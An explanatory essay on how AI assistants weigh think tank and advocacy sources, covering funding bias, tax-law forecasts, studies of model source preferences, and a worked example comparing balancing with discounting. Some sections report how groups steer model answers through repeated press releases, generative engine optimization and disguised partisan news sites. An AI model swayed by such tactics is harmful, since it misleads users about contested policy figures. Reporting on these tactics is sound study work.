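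An assistant shouldn't apply the 1.27 figure to think tanks. A drug company has one product to sell and measures a standard outcome, and other researchers often test the same drug without the company's money. Think tanks choose their own questions, and donors choose think tanks that already agree with them. Many policy figures also have no body of disinterested studies to compare them with. The drug research still makes it plausible that slant from funding can be moderate at think tanks too, and that a competent check of methods can miss it.

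### Growth forecasts for the 2017 tax law

Forecasts should provide a more direct test, because they can eventually be compared with what happened. In December 2017 Congress cut taxes on companies and individuals, and several organizations predicted how much larger the economy would be as a result. They included the Tax Foundation, which favors lower taxes on investment; the Tax Policy Center, a joint project of the Urban Institute and Brookings that conservatives often regard as left-leaning; and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation and CBO made the official forecasts.

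| Forecaster | Predicted increase in GDP |
|---|---|
| Tax Foundation | about 0.4% in 2018, 1.7% in the long run |
| Tax Policy Center | 0.8% in 2018, about zero in 2027 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.6% to 1.1% in 2027 |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | 0.7% on average over ten years |
| CBO (April 2018) | 0.7% on average, 2018 to 2028 |

The long-run forecasts rank as the groups' politics would suggest, with the Tax Foundation's highest and the Tax Policy Center's lowest. The first-year forecasts rank in the opposite order. Unlike the Tax Foundation's model, the Tax Policy Center's allowed for people spending their tax cuts straight away. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that the law had little, if any, effect on the economy in its first year. If that is right, an assistant that adjusted for politics would have made the Tax Foundation's first-year forecast more accurate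 by lowering it, but the Tax Policy Center's less accurate by raising it.

Later research suggests that the law's supporters promised too much. In *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (2024), the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimate that its business provisions raised corporate investment by about 11 percent and will raise pay by about $750 a year per worker in the long run. The least accurate forecast discussed here seems to be from a government office, the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which predicted at least $4,000 a year per household. A household can have more than one worker, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

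The long-run forecasts are much harder to check. Nobody can observe how the economy would have developed without the law, and the tariffs of 2018 and the pandemic of 2020 also affected it. The later research also covers only part of the law, while most of the forecasts covered all of it. People could still argue that the Tax Foundation's forecast of 1.7 percent was about right or that it was double the true effect.

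### The missing record

No one has compiled an accuracy record for a large group of think tanks and campaign groups on both sides, as CBO has for its own past errors, so it remains unsettled whether the left or the right is more slanted. The existing evidence is mixed, and none of it measures error. Right-leaning think tanks cite less science, and left-leaning ones cite their opponents less. In the immigration experiment, the anti-immigration teams' adjusted estimates were further from the moderates', but the pro-immigration teams got the worst ratings for their methods.

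Comparing the two sides' slant by their track records would take many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and one side's slant is 1 point larger than the other's. A researcher would need about 63 independent forecasts from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5 percent significance test. The 2017 tax law supplies one or two, and forecasts from organizations that share a model or an assumption aren't independent.

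For questions with public data, Miao and colleagues offer a partial substitute called the *m-value*, the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it by having AI agents with opposed and neutral beliefs run thousands of analyses. By this measure, 13.5 percent of the human teams' immigration results fell among the most extreme 5 percent of analyses, as did 40 percent of the teams' statistically significant results. The comparison analyses cost about $100 in total.

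An extreme result isn't necessarily wrong, because the common methods could share a flaw, and the m-value depends on which analyses the agents try. It also can't be calculated for a figure whose data are private. But the m-value measures how unusual an estimate is without anyone rating the organization, and a researcher could calculate it for the Cato Institute's fast-food estimate and the Berkeley one with a few hours of computing.

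## How language models judge sources now

Without accuracy records for think tanks, a model that discounts one has to rely on associations it learned in training. Those might be good enough, but only if the model can rank organizations roughly correctly, weigh that ranking sensibly against the evidence in front of it, and notice when several pages repeat one source. Three controlled studies from 2026 tested the second and third abilities using invented sources, news outlets, journals, shops and hotel sites, but not think tanks. Another study did test think tanks and bears on the first ability, but it came from a think tank with a stake in the answer.

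### What a source's name does on its own

One way to isolate a source preference is to invent both the facts and the sources, so that a model can't already know anything about either. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models, which anyone can download, 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The tables in a pair describe the same fictional person, company or building but differ in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers asked which detail was right, first with no sources and then with an invented source for each table. Their measure of preference is the change in the model's answer:

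$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

$P(A)$ is the probability the model gives to the detail in table A. Suppose it gives that detail 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when table A comes from a government registry and table B from a social media user. The preference for the registry is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting 0.55 removes any preference the model had for that answer without the sources. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because models also favor options based on the order they appear in, and averaged the result over all the pairs.

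All 13 models favored a table with a source over one without. They generally ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The ranking mostly held when the models could respond that the question was unanswerable. Most rarely gave that response, although they had no good evidence either way.

This order is a reasonable default, and it would push an assistant toward official estimates without any instruction. But the agencies were fictional, so the models were responding to official-sounding names. That preference doesn't help an assistant distinguish the Congressional Budget Office from the president's Council of Economic Advisers. It might also favor any advocacy organization that calls itself an institute, though the study didn't test such names.

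### Repetition beats credibility

The models' preference for government sources reversed when a less credible source appeared twice. Printing one social media user's table twice shifted the preference by 30 points on average, and every model then favored the user's version. Printing two copies, each from a different user, shifted it by 34 points. When both users' names appeared above a single table, so that two people supported the claim but the text appeared once, the preference shifted by only 6 points and the models still favored the government's version.

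Under the testimony formula, a copy of a source should add nothing, while a second independent source should add a good deal. The models responded about as strongly to a copy as to a second source. They hardly responded to a second source that added no text. An assistant that did this would become more confident in the 5.01 million job-loss figure with every news story that repeated it. A campaign group could exploit this by getting many sites to reprint its press release.

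Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to answer as the original did when no table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6 in a comparison between a government source and no source. The model's original preference for the government source also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

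The test covered only one model, and the repeated tables were identical. Pages in search results usually reword a press release, so a practical fix would have to treat paraphrases as copies while still giving credit to an organization that had done its own work.

### When the source outweighs the content

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, most of them small, to choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events from AllSides. For each event, one article came from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet.

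When the outlets' names were hidden, a model could judge only the headlines and text. Showing the names shifted most of the larger models toward the left-leaning and center outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name, the choices shifted with the names. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when they seemed to come from left-leaning or center outlets.

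So some of what looks like a preference for left-leaning arguments is a preference for certain outlets. A developer who only counted which articles a model picked could easily try to fix the wrong problem. Telling the models not to favor any source barely changed their choices, and sometimes pushed them further toward the left and center.

Some of the models' preferences depended on the subject, as they should. When the researchers varied the journal attached to a paper, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent of the time for computer vision papers. Their preferences among news outlets depended less on the subject.

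The models were worse at recognizing one source under two names. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent under its handle on the social network X. Models mostly connected names that looked alike, and Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this. A model that matches names by appearance might also give one of the two EPIs the other's reputation, even though neither is an impostor.

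Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 mostly newer models as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. A separate model, which couldn't see where an item came from, judged which of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers then compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results to work out which sites each agent preferred. The agents largely agreed. For example, ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

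The researchers then compared items that differed by one requirement. A user might ask for a hotel with parking and a pool for under $150 a night, and one of two hotels has no pool. Counting only the cases where the agent chose one item and not the other, the median results were:

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent chose the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
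| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

The middle row gives a rough measure of how much the source counted. When both sources were neutral, the better item was about four times as likely to win as a worse item missing one requirement. Giving the worse item a preferred source and the better item a dispreferred one multiplied the worse item's odds by about nine. The change in sources therefore had roughly the same effect as one and a half missing requirements. If agents treated think tanks the same way, an agent might choose a preferred institute's estimate for the wrong bill over a dispreferred institute's estimate for the right one.

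Items from different sites can also differ in ways the requirements don't capture, such as how fully the site describes them. The researchers therefore swapped the displayed sources while keeping each item's title and text. Every model chose the same item more often when it seemed to come from a preferred source, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products and by 9 to 21 for scholarly papers, which are closer to policy research.

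### How training creates a preference

Song and colleagues also showed how a preference like this could develop. They invented three pairs of online shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products. The correct choice was always the better product. When the first shop in a pair had the better product in 80 percent of the training choices, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time when both products were equally good. When it had the better product in only 20 percent, they chose it 25 to 29 percent of the time. Balanced training left the models at about 50 percent and also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon.

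The models had learned something true about the shops and then applied it where it no longer helped. A shop's record is informative when nobody has examined the product, but not when a check shows that two products are equally good. Models could misjudge think tanks on either side in the same way, depending on whose reports did better in training.

Missing information seems to bring these associations into play. When a listing didn't include a price, some agents justified choosing a preferred shop by saying that it was usually cheap. The researchers tried three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements. They added an identical price to both listings, told the model that the shop had no relation to the price, or told it that the dispreferred shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop, without a remedy and with each one:

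| Model | No remedy | Same price added | "No relation" | "Other shop is cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |

Supplying the price helped every model, though two still chose the preferred shop at least about 90 percent of the time. Telling the model to ignore the association did almost nothing, much like Khan's instruction not to be biased. The third remedy often worked best, but it replaces one assumption about the shops with another. A developer would be doing the same by telling a model that Heritage's figures were usually accurate just to offset a suspected bias.

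Models do respond to instructions about what to consider. In another of Khan's tests, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48 percent of the time by default and 70 percent of the time when told to focus on price. So for policy figures, it may be more useful to tell an assistant to compare the phase-in dates and assumed job losses in two estimates than to tell it to be fair to both institutes.

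### Recognizing an interested party

A model that discounts well also has to notice when a source has something to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this against a formal model of a rational listener. The listener assumes that a speaker cares partly about the listener's outcome, $R_L$, and partly about their own, $R_S$:

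$$R = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 for a purely self-interested speaker to 1 for a purely benevolent one. A recommendation should count less when the speaker is less benevolent or has more to gain from persuading.

In one experiment, a stranger, neighbor, friend or lover recommended something and stood to gain between nothing and $1,000. The researchers asked each language model how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the reward was, and how good the recommended option was. They checked whether the third answer followed from the first two, as it would for the rational listener. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading models of the time. Models that reason at length before answering had lower correlations, with 0.72 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

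The results were much worse for real advertising. The researchers tested three of the same models on 300 sponsored messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations were all below 0.2, and some were about zero. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to at most about 0.31. Longer messages generally gave worse results than shorter ones.

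A think tank report is more like the advertisements than the simple stories. It is long, and the organization may call itself independent, so the reader has to work out the organization's interest. All the models Wu and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that an assistant should be told explicitly what an organization's interest is, because it may not take that into account otherwise.

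Models can also react to the author in the wrong direction. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 controversial topics and then rate how far they agreed with each one. When no author was given, the ratings were generally above 90 percent, whichever model had written the statements. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings from all four models. On international politics, DeepSeek's fell by 24 points and Grok's by 14. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, mentions a drop of up to 75 percent for DeepSeek, but a drop that large is far from typical.

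In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it came from "a person" and at 0 when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to hold the opposite view. Under the testimony formula, a claim deserves more weight when it goes against the position expected of its source. The rated statements were mostly opinions, and a rating of agreement with an opinion isn't a probability that it is true. But if a model did the same with policy figures, it would reject the Employment Policies Institute's figure precisely when the institute reported that a higher minimum wage had eliminated no jobs.

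### Five models rate 26 think tanks

The study of think tanks came from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025), in *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality*, asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to rate 26 prominent American think tanks on 12 criteria, including moral integrity, objectivity and research quality. The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding*, an article in a conservative magazine, gives the average scores out of 5. They are easier to interpret in a grid:

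| | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the center | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Further from the center | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The most quoted comparison is between the center-left's score of 3.9 and the right's 2.8. That gap of 1.1 reflects both political side and distance from the center, because the right-leaning group is further from the center than the center-left group. Between groups at a similar distance from the center, the gap is about half as large. Being further from the center lowers a think tank's score about as much as being on the right does, which is why the left and the center-right tie.

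The gap between center-left and right-leaning think tanks was larger for objectivity. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign site, center-left think tanks such as Brookings and Third Way averaged 3.4, while right-leaning ones such as Heritage and AEI itself averaged 1.8.

AEI has an interest in the result, since it was in the group that the models rated lowest and the study suggests that those ratings are unfair. But outsiders can easily check the result by putting the same questions to the same models. According to the summary of *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality*, the order of the groups also held across different models, measures and settings. The meaning of the scores is more open to doubt.

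In their study of think tanks' citations, Kim and colleagues code Heritage, Cato and Hoover as R but AEI as N, like RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Moving AEI out of the right-leaning group would change that group's average, though perhaps not by much.

The ratings may also not match how models use sources. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 cases. In 139, models favored the same source both ways, but more strongly when asked directly which was more credible. In 38, they favored the opposite source when asked. So a score of 1.8 for objectivity doesn't show how much less an assistant would use a think tank's figures.

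### Political bias or a difference in quality?

AEI interprets the scores as evidence of political bias, and other research makes this plausible. Users in a study by Westwood and colleagues perceived a left lean on 18 of the 30 questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The larger models in Khan's study also tended to favor left-leaning and center outlets over right-leaning ones. Some of AEI's criteria, such as moral integrity, seem especially likely to reflect political views. People on the left and right disagree about what moral integrity requires of a think tank, so there may be no correct score for it.

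The other explanation is that the think tanks differ in quality and the models' ratings reflect this. Left-leaning think tanks cite science far more often than right-leaning ones, although that doesn't make their figures more accurate. Media Bias Fact Check gives AEI only medium credibility, which could support the models' ratings or be one of their sources.

Quality could also vary by subject. Indiana University's *Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* ranks conservative-leaning organizations near the top for influence, while its expertise rankings are more ideologically mixed. These results don't fit the claim that right-leaning think tanks are worse at everything.

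Both readings could be partly right. The models may also be repeating the opinions of the people who write most about think tanks, in which case the scores measure reputation, fair or not.

To separate the readings, researchers could give models reports on the same questions from center-left and right-leaning think tanks. The models would rate the reports' research quality with the real names, with no names, and with the names swapped. If the gap in ratings between the two groups were 1.1 points with the real names and 0.3 without them, the content would account for 0.3 points and the names for the other 0.8.

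That 0.8 wouldn't necessarily be bias, because an organization's record can reveal problems that a single report doesn't, such as selective reporting. The second step is to compare organizations with equally good records, measured by past forecasts or by m-values for their published estimates. If models still rate the right-leaning organizations lower, that is evidence of political bias, but if the gap disappears, the models were responding to a real difference. The same test would detect a bias against the left.

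In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three language models classify 2,302 news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, then compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the outlets it rated unreliable. But among the outlets it rated reliable, all three models classified right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than left-leaning or centrist ones.

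This is evidence of political bias in how models judge news, though it depends on NewsGuard's ratings being fair. The models' bias is even worse if NewsGuard is too hard on conservative outlets, but the models may have been right if it is too lenient. The models may also have reacted to style. When Loru and colleagues asked them which words on a homepage had decided their rating, the models often named "trump", "deep state" and "fake news" for the unreliable outlets.

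The models also had trouble with sources of middling quality. Media Bias Fact Check gives AEI a medium credibility rating. Of the outlets with that rating, GPT-4o mini classified 75 percent as unreliable, Llama 3.1 66 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half. Many think tanks probably belong in this middle range, where an assistant most needs a finer judgment than reliable or unreliable.

Even without the political question, the models' rankings are only moderately accurate. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, audited nine models' ratings of news outlets. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and those of human experts, where 1 means an identical ranking. Think tanks are probably harder to rate than news outlets, because models have fewer published ratings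 of them to learn from.

### Different models, different sources

A model has to find a source before it can discount it. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually had less than a tenth of their sources in common.

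About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude hardly ever cited either kind, and more than half of its citations were to news. The most-cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. In 2025, xAI had instructed Grok to assume that the media are biased, so either that instruction was no longer in place or it didn't stop Grok from relying on a major newspaper.

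The low overlap seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which models largely preferred the same sources. One likely explanation is that the models search for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini mostly searched for positions and hardly ever for polls. Two models with the same preferences will still cite different sources if they choose from different search results.

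Correcting how models rate think tanks would therefore fix only part of the problem. Two assistants that rate both institutes identically will still give different answers if one finds only the Economic Policy Institute's report and the other finds only the news story with the 5.01 million figure. Users may not realize why the answers differ, because assistants seldom explain who is behind a source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one of 168 election answers identified a cited site as partisan in an audit by NewsGuard, which sells source labels.

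## The policies compared in numbers, and how organizations respond to them

Nobody has measured the slant of real think tanks well enough to say which policy gives the most accurate answers, but an invented example can show what the choice depends on.

### An invented example

Suppose a wage law will eliminate some number of jobs, measured in thousands. Advocate A opposes the law and overstates the losses by 20 on average, though its slant varies from report to report with a standard deviation of 15. Advocate B supports the law and understates the losses by 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If the true loss is 100, A's reports will average 120 and B's will average 60. The slant in official estimates averages zero but varies from law to law with a standard deviation of 15. Every report also contains random error with a standard deviation of 5, and all the errors are independent.

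The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, as in CBO's evaluations of its forecasts, so it reflects both the average error and the variance. The variance of a single report is $15^2+5^2=250$ for both A and the official estimate, and $30^2+5^2=925$ for B.

| Policy | Average error | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing: the midpoint of A and B | −10 | 294 | 19.8 |
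| Discounting: correct both, then weight them | 0 | 197 | 14.0 |
| Discounting, but assuming that A has no slant | +15.7 | 197 | 21.1 |
| Official estimate alone | 0 | 250 | 15.8 |
| Official estimate pooled with A and B, both corrected | 0 | 110 | 10.5 |
| Checking A | 0 | 50 | 7.1 |

Balancing leaves the arithmetic to the user, and the example assumes that the user takes the midpoint. The two slants partly cancel, which leaves an average error of $(20-40)/2=-10$. Averaging two independent reports also reduces the variance to $(250+925)/4$, or about 294:

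$$\sqrt{10^2+294}\approx 19.8$$

An assistant that discounts first subtracts 20 from A's figure and adds 40 to B's. It then weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the more erratic source counts for less:

$$w_A=\frac{1/250}{1/250+1/925}\approx 0.79 \qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1/250+1/925}\approx 197$$

The square root of 197 is 14.0. Both steps help. Correcting the figures and then taking a simple midpoint would give 17.1.

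The official estimate alone has an error of 15.8, the same as A's figure after the assistant corrects it, so the official estimate's only advantage in this example is that it needs no correction. Pooling it with both advocates' figures lowers the error to 10.5. Pooling also reduces the harm from a slant in the official estimate that the assistant hasn't noticed. If that slant were 20, the official estimate alone would have an error of 25.5, while the pooled estimate would have an error of 13.7.

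Checking does best because it reduces the largest uncertainty, how slanted this particular report is. If the assistant traces A's assumptions until its remaining uncertainty about the slant has a standard deviation of 5, the typical error is $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7.1$. Adding the other two sources would lower it only to 6.3. If one check in five misjudged A's slant by a further 20, the error from checking alone would rise to 11.4, which is still lower than the error from discounting both advocates perfectly.

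### How accurate the discount has to be

In the third row, the assistant corrects properly for B's slant but treats A as disinterested. A's slant of 20 then enters the answer with a weight of 0.79, and the typical error rises to 21.1. That is worse than the error from taking the midpoint, which doesn't require estimating either slant. Discounting is more accurate than balancing only if the assistant's estimates of the slants are roughly right.

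The assistant's estimate of slant can be quite rough. If it is right about B, it can assume any slant for A between about +2 and +38 and still do better than the midpoint. It needs to get the direction right and avoid wildly exaggerating the size.

An assistant that ignored both slants, but still gave B less weight for being erratic, would have an error of 15.8. Correcting only B's slant would raise the error to 21.1, because the two slants had been offsetting each other. This is the strongest numerical argument against discounting only the left or only the right. An assistant that discounts the Heritage Foundation and takes the Center for American Progress at its word, or the reverse, could be less accurate than one that discounts neither.

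The case for balancing is good when rivals are about equally slanted and equally erratic, and it weakens as they diverge. If B's slant had a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 15, the mirror image of A's, the midpoint would have an error of 11.2. Perfect discounting would have the same error, because it would weight the two equally and its corrections would cancel.

The ranking of the policies depends on the numbers, which could easily differ for real organizations. The example also assumes that each organization's slant stays the same however the assistant uses its figures. But organizations that want to influence policy have good reason to find out how assistants treat them.

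### Exaggerating to offset a discount

If A learns that the assistant always subtracts 20, it can inflate its figures by another 20. The assistant's correction then removes only the new exaggeration, and the typical error returns to 21.1. A fixed discount therefore fails against an organization that knows about it.

The incentive to exaggerate is worst when the discount depends on ideology. If the assistant subtracts 20 from the estimate of every institute that opposes the law, it also cuts the figure of an honest, unbiased institute, which can then get its real estimate across only by inflating it. Basing the discount on each institute's own record reduces this problem, because exaggerating now means a larger discount later. But a forecast about the 2030s can't be checked until then, so the larger discount may come too late to matter.

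Under balancing, if A raises its figure by 20, the midpoint rises by 10. If B responds by lowering its figure by 20, the midpoint returns to where it was, but the public sees two figures that are 40 further apart. The median of several estimates is harder to shift this way, because the highest estimate can rise without changing it.

A's easiest response to checking is to withhold the data behind its figures. The assistant then has to fall back on discounting them, which leaves an error of 15.8 for A alone. Giving less weight to figures published without data, which they deserve anyway, makes this tactic less attractive. A cleverer response is to slant the figures through defensible choices of method, which reviewers mostly accept.

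### Optimizing pages for AI citation

Organizations also compete over which figures an assistant reads. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means writing and formatting web pages so that AI systems are more likely to use and cite them. Advocacy groups can find plenty of advice on it, including *Own the AI Answer* (2025), a guide from Quorum, which sells public-affairs software. In its example, a legislative aide asks an assistant how a bill would affect the local economy, and if the assistant cites the coalition's own study, "you control the narrative". The guide recommends using the exact questions people ask as headings, such as how many jobs offshore wind creates in North Carolina, and putting a short answer under each one so that a model can copy it cleanly.

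On Think Tanks' *Making AI work for you* (2025) gives think tanks similar but gentler advice. The organization, which studies and supports think tanks, noticed that assistants described its work more accurately when its pages had clear headings, summaries and FAQs. It also reports that visits from AI search tools doubled in two months. Soapbox, a design agency that sells this service to research groups, warns in *Findability in the age of AI* that AI may skip a dense 100-page PDF. It also suggests encouraging citations in Wikipedia, and Quorum advises groups to keep their own Wikipedia pages up to date. That could also affect how much an assistant discounts an organization's claims, if it uses Wikipedia to find out who the organization is.

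Quorum tells groups to cite primary data, link to the text of the bill and upload their methods, which would make advocacy research easier to check. But it also tells them to spread their message through Reddit threads and op-eds, which puts the same figure on more pages. In the invented example, if B's figure appears on three pages and A's on one, an assistant that averages the four pages has a typical error of 34.1 instead of 19.8. Models tend to make a version of this mistake by treating a repeated claim as further support.

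The formatting advice is less certain to work than the vendors suggest. Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested it in *VoteGEO-Bench*, using stored web pages about the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 Japanese general election. They had a model rewrite one page to favor a chosen party, left the other pages unchanged, and measured how the answer changed. They compared 11 rewriting methods across three small or older models.

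Reorganizing the page and adding arguments for the party worked best overall. For Japan's larger parties, reorganization raised the share of answers that mentioned the party by 4.3 points, from 72.4 percent. For the smallest parties, it raised the share by 4.1 points, from 28.6 percent. Adding quotations, statistics or references to authorities helped less, with gains of 1.8 points for the larger parties and 1.0 for the smallest. If the same holds for think tanks, an organization could gain more from reorganizing a page than from adding evidence to it.

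These effects are modest for one rewritten page, and they include any mention of a party, favorable or not. The experiment also ran without web search, so it can't show whether a rewritten page would be easier to find. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most GEO methods were ineffective or harmful, while ordinary search engine optimization still worked.

However, interested parties can be cited without much optimization. Zhang and Xiao also classified the sources that four AI systems cited when people asked which Japanese party to vote for. Parties', candidates' and other organizations' own websites made up 25 to 44 percent of the citations, while independent institutions such as government agencies made up 1.4 to 3.0 percent. Party websites are a natural source for that question, so the shares would probably be different for a question about job losses. *Exposing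 Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) found that about 30 percent of citations in US political answers went to sources where it is easy to publish.

When organizations optimize their pages, this works mainly against balancing, because an assistant may choose the organization with the best FAQ to represent each side. Optimization has less effect on an assistant that starts with the official estimate, and it can even help one that checks claims if the optimized page includes the data.

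### Sites that pass as local news

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on generative engine optimization (GEO), proposes judging a page by whether it is truthful, keeps its original meaning, makes the necessary disclosures and contains no hidden instructions. It argues that a publisher's wish to be visible doesn't by itself make a page manipulative. Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers fail the disclosure test.

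In late October 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR published an investigation of a network of such sites, most of which promoted Democrats. Smith (2026) describes it in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. When asked which candidates in a competitive Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan". One of its sources was the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR found that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann, and that it was one of ten such "local news" sites. NPR could not identify who runs them.

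Republicans use the tactic too. In *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, the left-leaning newsletter Popular Information identified at least six sites run by One Nation, a group allied with Senate Republicans that doesn't have to disclose its donors. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, calls itself independent and praises the state's Republican senator. It discloses its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site. One Nation registered the web address in March 2026, but an article on the site is dated January, which makes the site look more established. The newsletter found the sites through their Facebook and Instagram ads and didn't test whether AI assistants cite them.

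The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) reported on the California Courier, a conservative-leaning site that has the statement "Our mission is transparency" on its Facebook page but doesn't disclose who owns it.

These sites promote candidates rather than publish job-loss estimates, but a campaign group could hide the source of a statistic in the same way. Discounting would then fail, because it depends on knowing the source. Suppose the assistant in the example has corrected the figures from A and B, and then finds B's original figure on one page that looks like a neutral newspaper. If it trusts that page as much as an official source, its typical error rises from 14.0 to 25.5, which is worse than using a simple midpoint.

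The assistant could protect itself by not assuming that an unfamiliar site is neutral. If it allowed for a slant in either direction with a standard deviation of 40, the disguised page would raise its error only to 15.0. However, it would also give real local newspapers little weight until it found out who publishes them. The assistant could also protect itself by checking where the disguised page got its figure, which would lead either back to B or to no source at all. NewsGuard found in its audit of election answers that assistants seldom flag such sites.

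### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

An assistant has to be able to read a source to weigh it, but many publishers charge for access, and many also block *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Publishers usually block them with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should stay out of. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally respect the file.

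*Is Misinformation More Open* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites. It found that 60.0 percent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023. Some sites also refuse to serve pages to crawlers that identify themselves, regardless of their robots.txt rules, and about a quarter of each group appeared to do this to one of Anthropic's crawlers.

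Blocking also varies with an outlet's political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0 percent of the politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. The rate was 55.4 percent for outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7 percent for those rated low. Both studies took their ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, so any bias among its raters carries over to their results.

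*New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a similar pattern in 153 American outlets. Center-left sites kept less than 40 percent of their content open to AI crawlers, while far-right sites kept nearly 80 percent open. The press release comes from political consultants who want lawmakers to regulate AI, and it also takes its ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, so it adds less support than a fully independent study would.

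Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for an effect on training data. In FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models, the share of text from sources with high factual ratings fell by 41 percent between the 2020 and 2025 releases. The share of strongly partisan material rose by 29 percent on the right and 19 percent on the left. The timing fits the spread of blocking, but other changes on the web or in the collection could also have caused the shift.

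A site that keeps its pages out of training data may still let an assistant read them to answer a question. News outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler more often than the one that fetches pages for users. Licensing deals also affect access. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Washington Post, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers and block others, so two assistants could find different evidence on the same question because of contracts their companies signed. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) warns that publishers who block crawlers may also lose visibility in AI answers, so some could stop blocking them.

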